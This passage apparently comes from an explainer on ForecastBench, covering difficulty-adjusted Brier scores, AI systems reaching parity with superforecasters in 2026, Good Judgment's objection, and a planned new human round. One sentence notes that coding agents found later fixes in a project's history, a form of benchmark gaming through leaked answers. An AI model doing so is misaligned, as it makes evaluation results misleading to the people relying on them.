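A small example shows how this connects people and models that share no questions. Suppose an older model answered both sets:

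| Average Brier score | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| New model | – | 0.12 |

The older model scored 0.03 worse on the 2026 questions, so the fit treats them as 0.03 harder. The new model should therefore score 0.09 on the 2024 questions, just ahead of the superforecasters.

However, the older model may have done worse partly because its knowledge was two years out of date. If that accounts for 0.02 of the change in its score, the questions were only 0.01 harder, the new model should score 0.11, and the superforecasters are ahead. ForecastBench limits this error by dropping models from the difficulty estimates a year after their training data ends. No single model can then link 2024 to 2026, so the comparison needs a longer chain of models, and each link adds noise.

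This measure uses the evaluated models' scores, so it is not a difficulty anchor in the strict sense. One model's direct influence is small. If 100 forecasters answer the same questions and one scores 0.2 worse on a question than its general record predicts, the estimated difficulty rises by about 0.002. A model that is equally bad on every question has no effect on the estimates, because $a_i$ accounts for its overall weakness. Weaknesses that most models share matter more, because the fit attributes them to question difficulty.

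The difficulty estimates also change as new results arrive. ForecastBench's secondary leaderboard, for models without tools or market prices, uses two-way fixed effects for market questions as well. All 2,987 of its market question difficulties changed over the same five days in which none changed on the main leaderboard. These changes don't affect comparisons between models that answered identical questions.

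### The standings

The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight. In March 2026 the superforecasters led with a Brier Index of 70.6, compared with 67.9 for the best AI systems. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November, describes AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on the benchmark.

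Market questions were the last on which people led:

| Brier Index, market questions | Superforecasters | Best-placed named AI system |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| August 2026 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

The superforecasters' performance relative to the market was the same in April and August. Their forecasts date from 2024, and on the 57 resolved market questions they score 0.0830 against the market's 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173 in both months. But $\bar d$, which ForecastBench adds to every forecaster's score, rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions entered the pool. Index values from different months are therefore not comparable, and setting April's 80.3 for people against August's 76.6 for Cassi would give the wrong leader.

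Cassi's difference from the market is −0.0220, so it leads the superforecasters by 0.0047. This lead is well within the noise, as the 95% interval for the superforecasters alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. On questions where both prices are known, the due-date price has a Brier score 0.0076 lower than the ten-day-old price in the prompts, so a system that looks up live prices could gain more than Cassi's lead. Readers can't tell from the published scores whether Cassi's system does this.

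### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in April that the comparison is extrapolated, not head to head. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the difficulty adjustment a serious attempt at a real problem but says it cannot replace results on the same questions. After the July announcement, its *Not So Fast* added that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, though research on forecasting tournaments has found that teams beat individuals.

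The organisers largely accept the first point. Bastani and colleagues had already described the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models", and according to the July announcement, the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. But they argue that adjusted scores work much better than raw ones. Dominus reports that in the organisers' simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

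The objection is strongest for dataset questions, where people and new models are compared through other models. On market questions, they are compared through market prices instead. This avoids the problem of stale models but assumes that prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If traders now use AI forecasts and prices have improved, new systems are measured against a more accurate reference than the superforecasters were, and the leaderboard understates their performance.

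Researchers can avoid extrapolation by running a new system on old questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) did this with ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, including the July 2024 set. Its system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But a system that searches the web may find the answer, much as coding agents found later fixes in a project's history. The developers found leaked information in only 1.65% of search results, but even that could affect the 0.003 gap between the scores.

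### What a fresh human round would settle

The Institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If people and current models answer the same questions on the same date, a paired comparison would need no estimate of difficulty. The organisers could also test the difficulty adjustment by calculating the gap between the two groups as if they had answered different questions, then checking whether it matches the direct result.

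Metaculus already runs contests of this kind. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The 2026 result supports the claim of parity without relying on ForecastBench's adjustment.

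A new round would produce results on the dataset questions much sooner than on the market questions. Some dataset forecasts resolve after a week, but only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024 had resolved two years later. If the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters varies between questions about as much as the superforecasters' advantage over the market does, distinguishing a lead of 0.0047 from zero would take roughly 740 resolved market questions. A round the size of the last one could detect only a much larger lead.

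It also would not address Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. The company expects a round of the same design to "merely reset the clock". The organisers could address this by randomly assigning some superforecasters to teams that can discuss and revise their forecasts, and others to work alone on the same questions. That would show how much the 2024 format lowered people's accuracy, and whether AI systems have caught up with superforecasters at their best.
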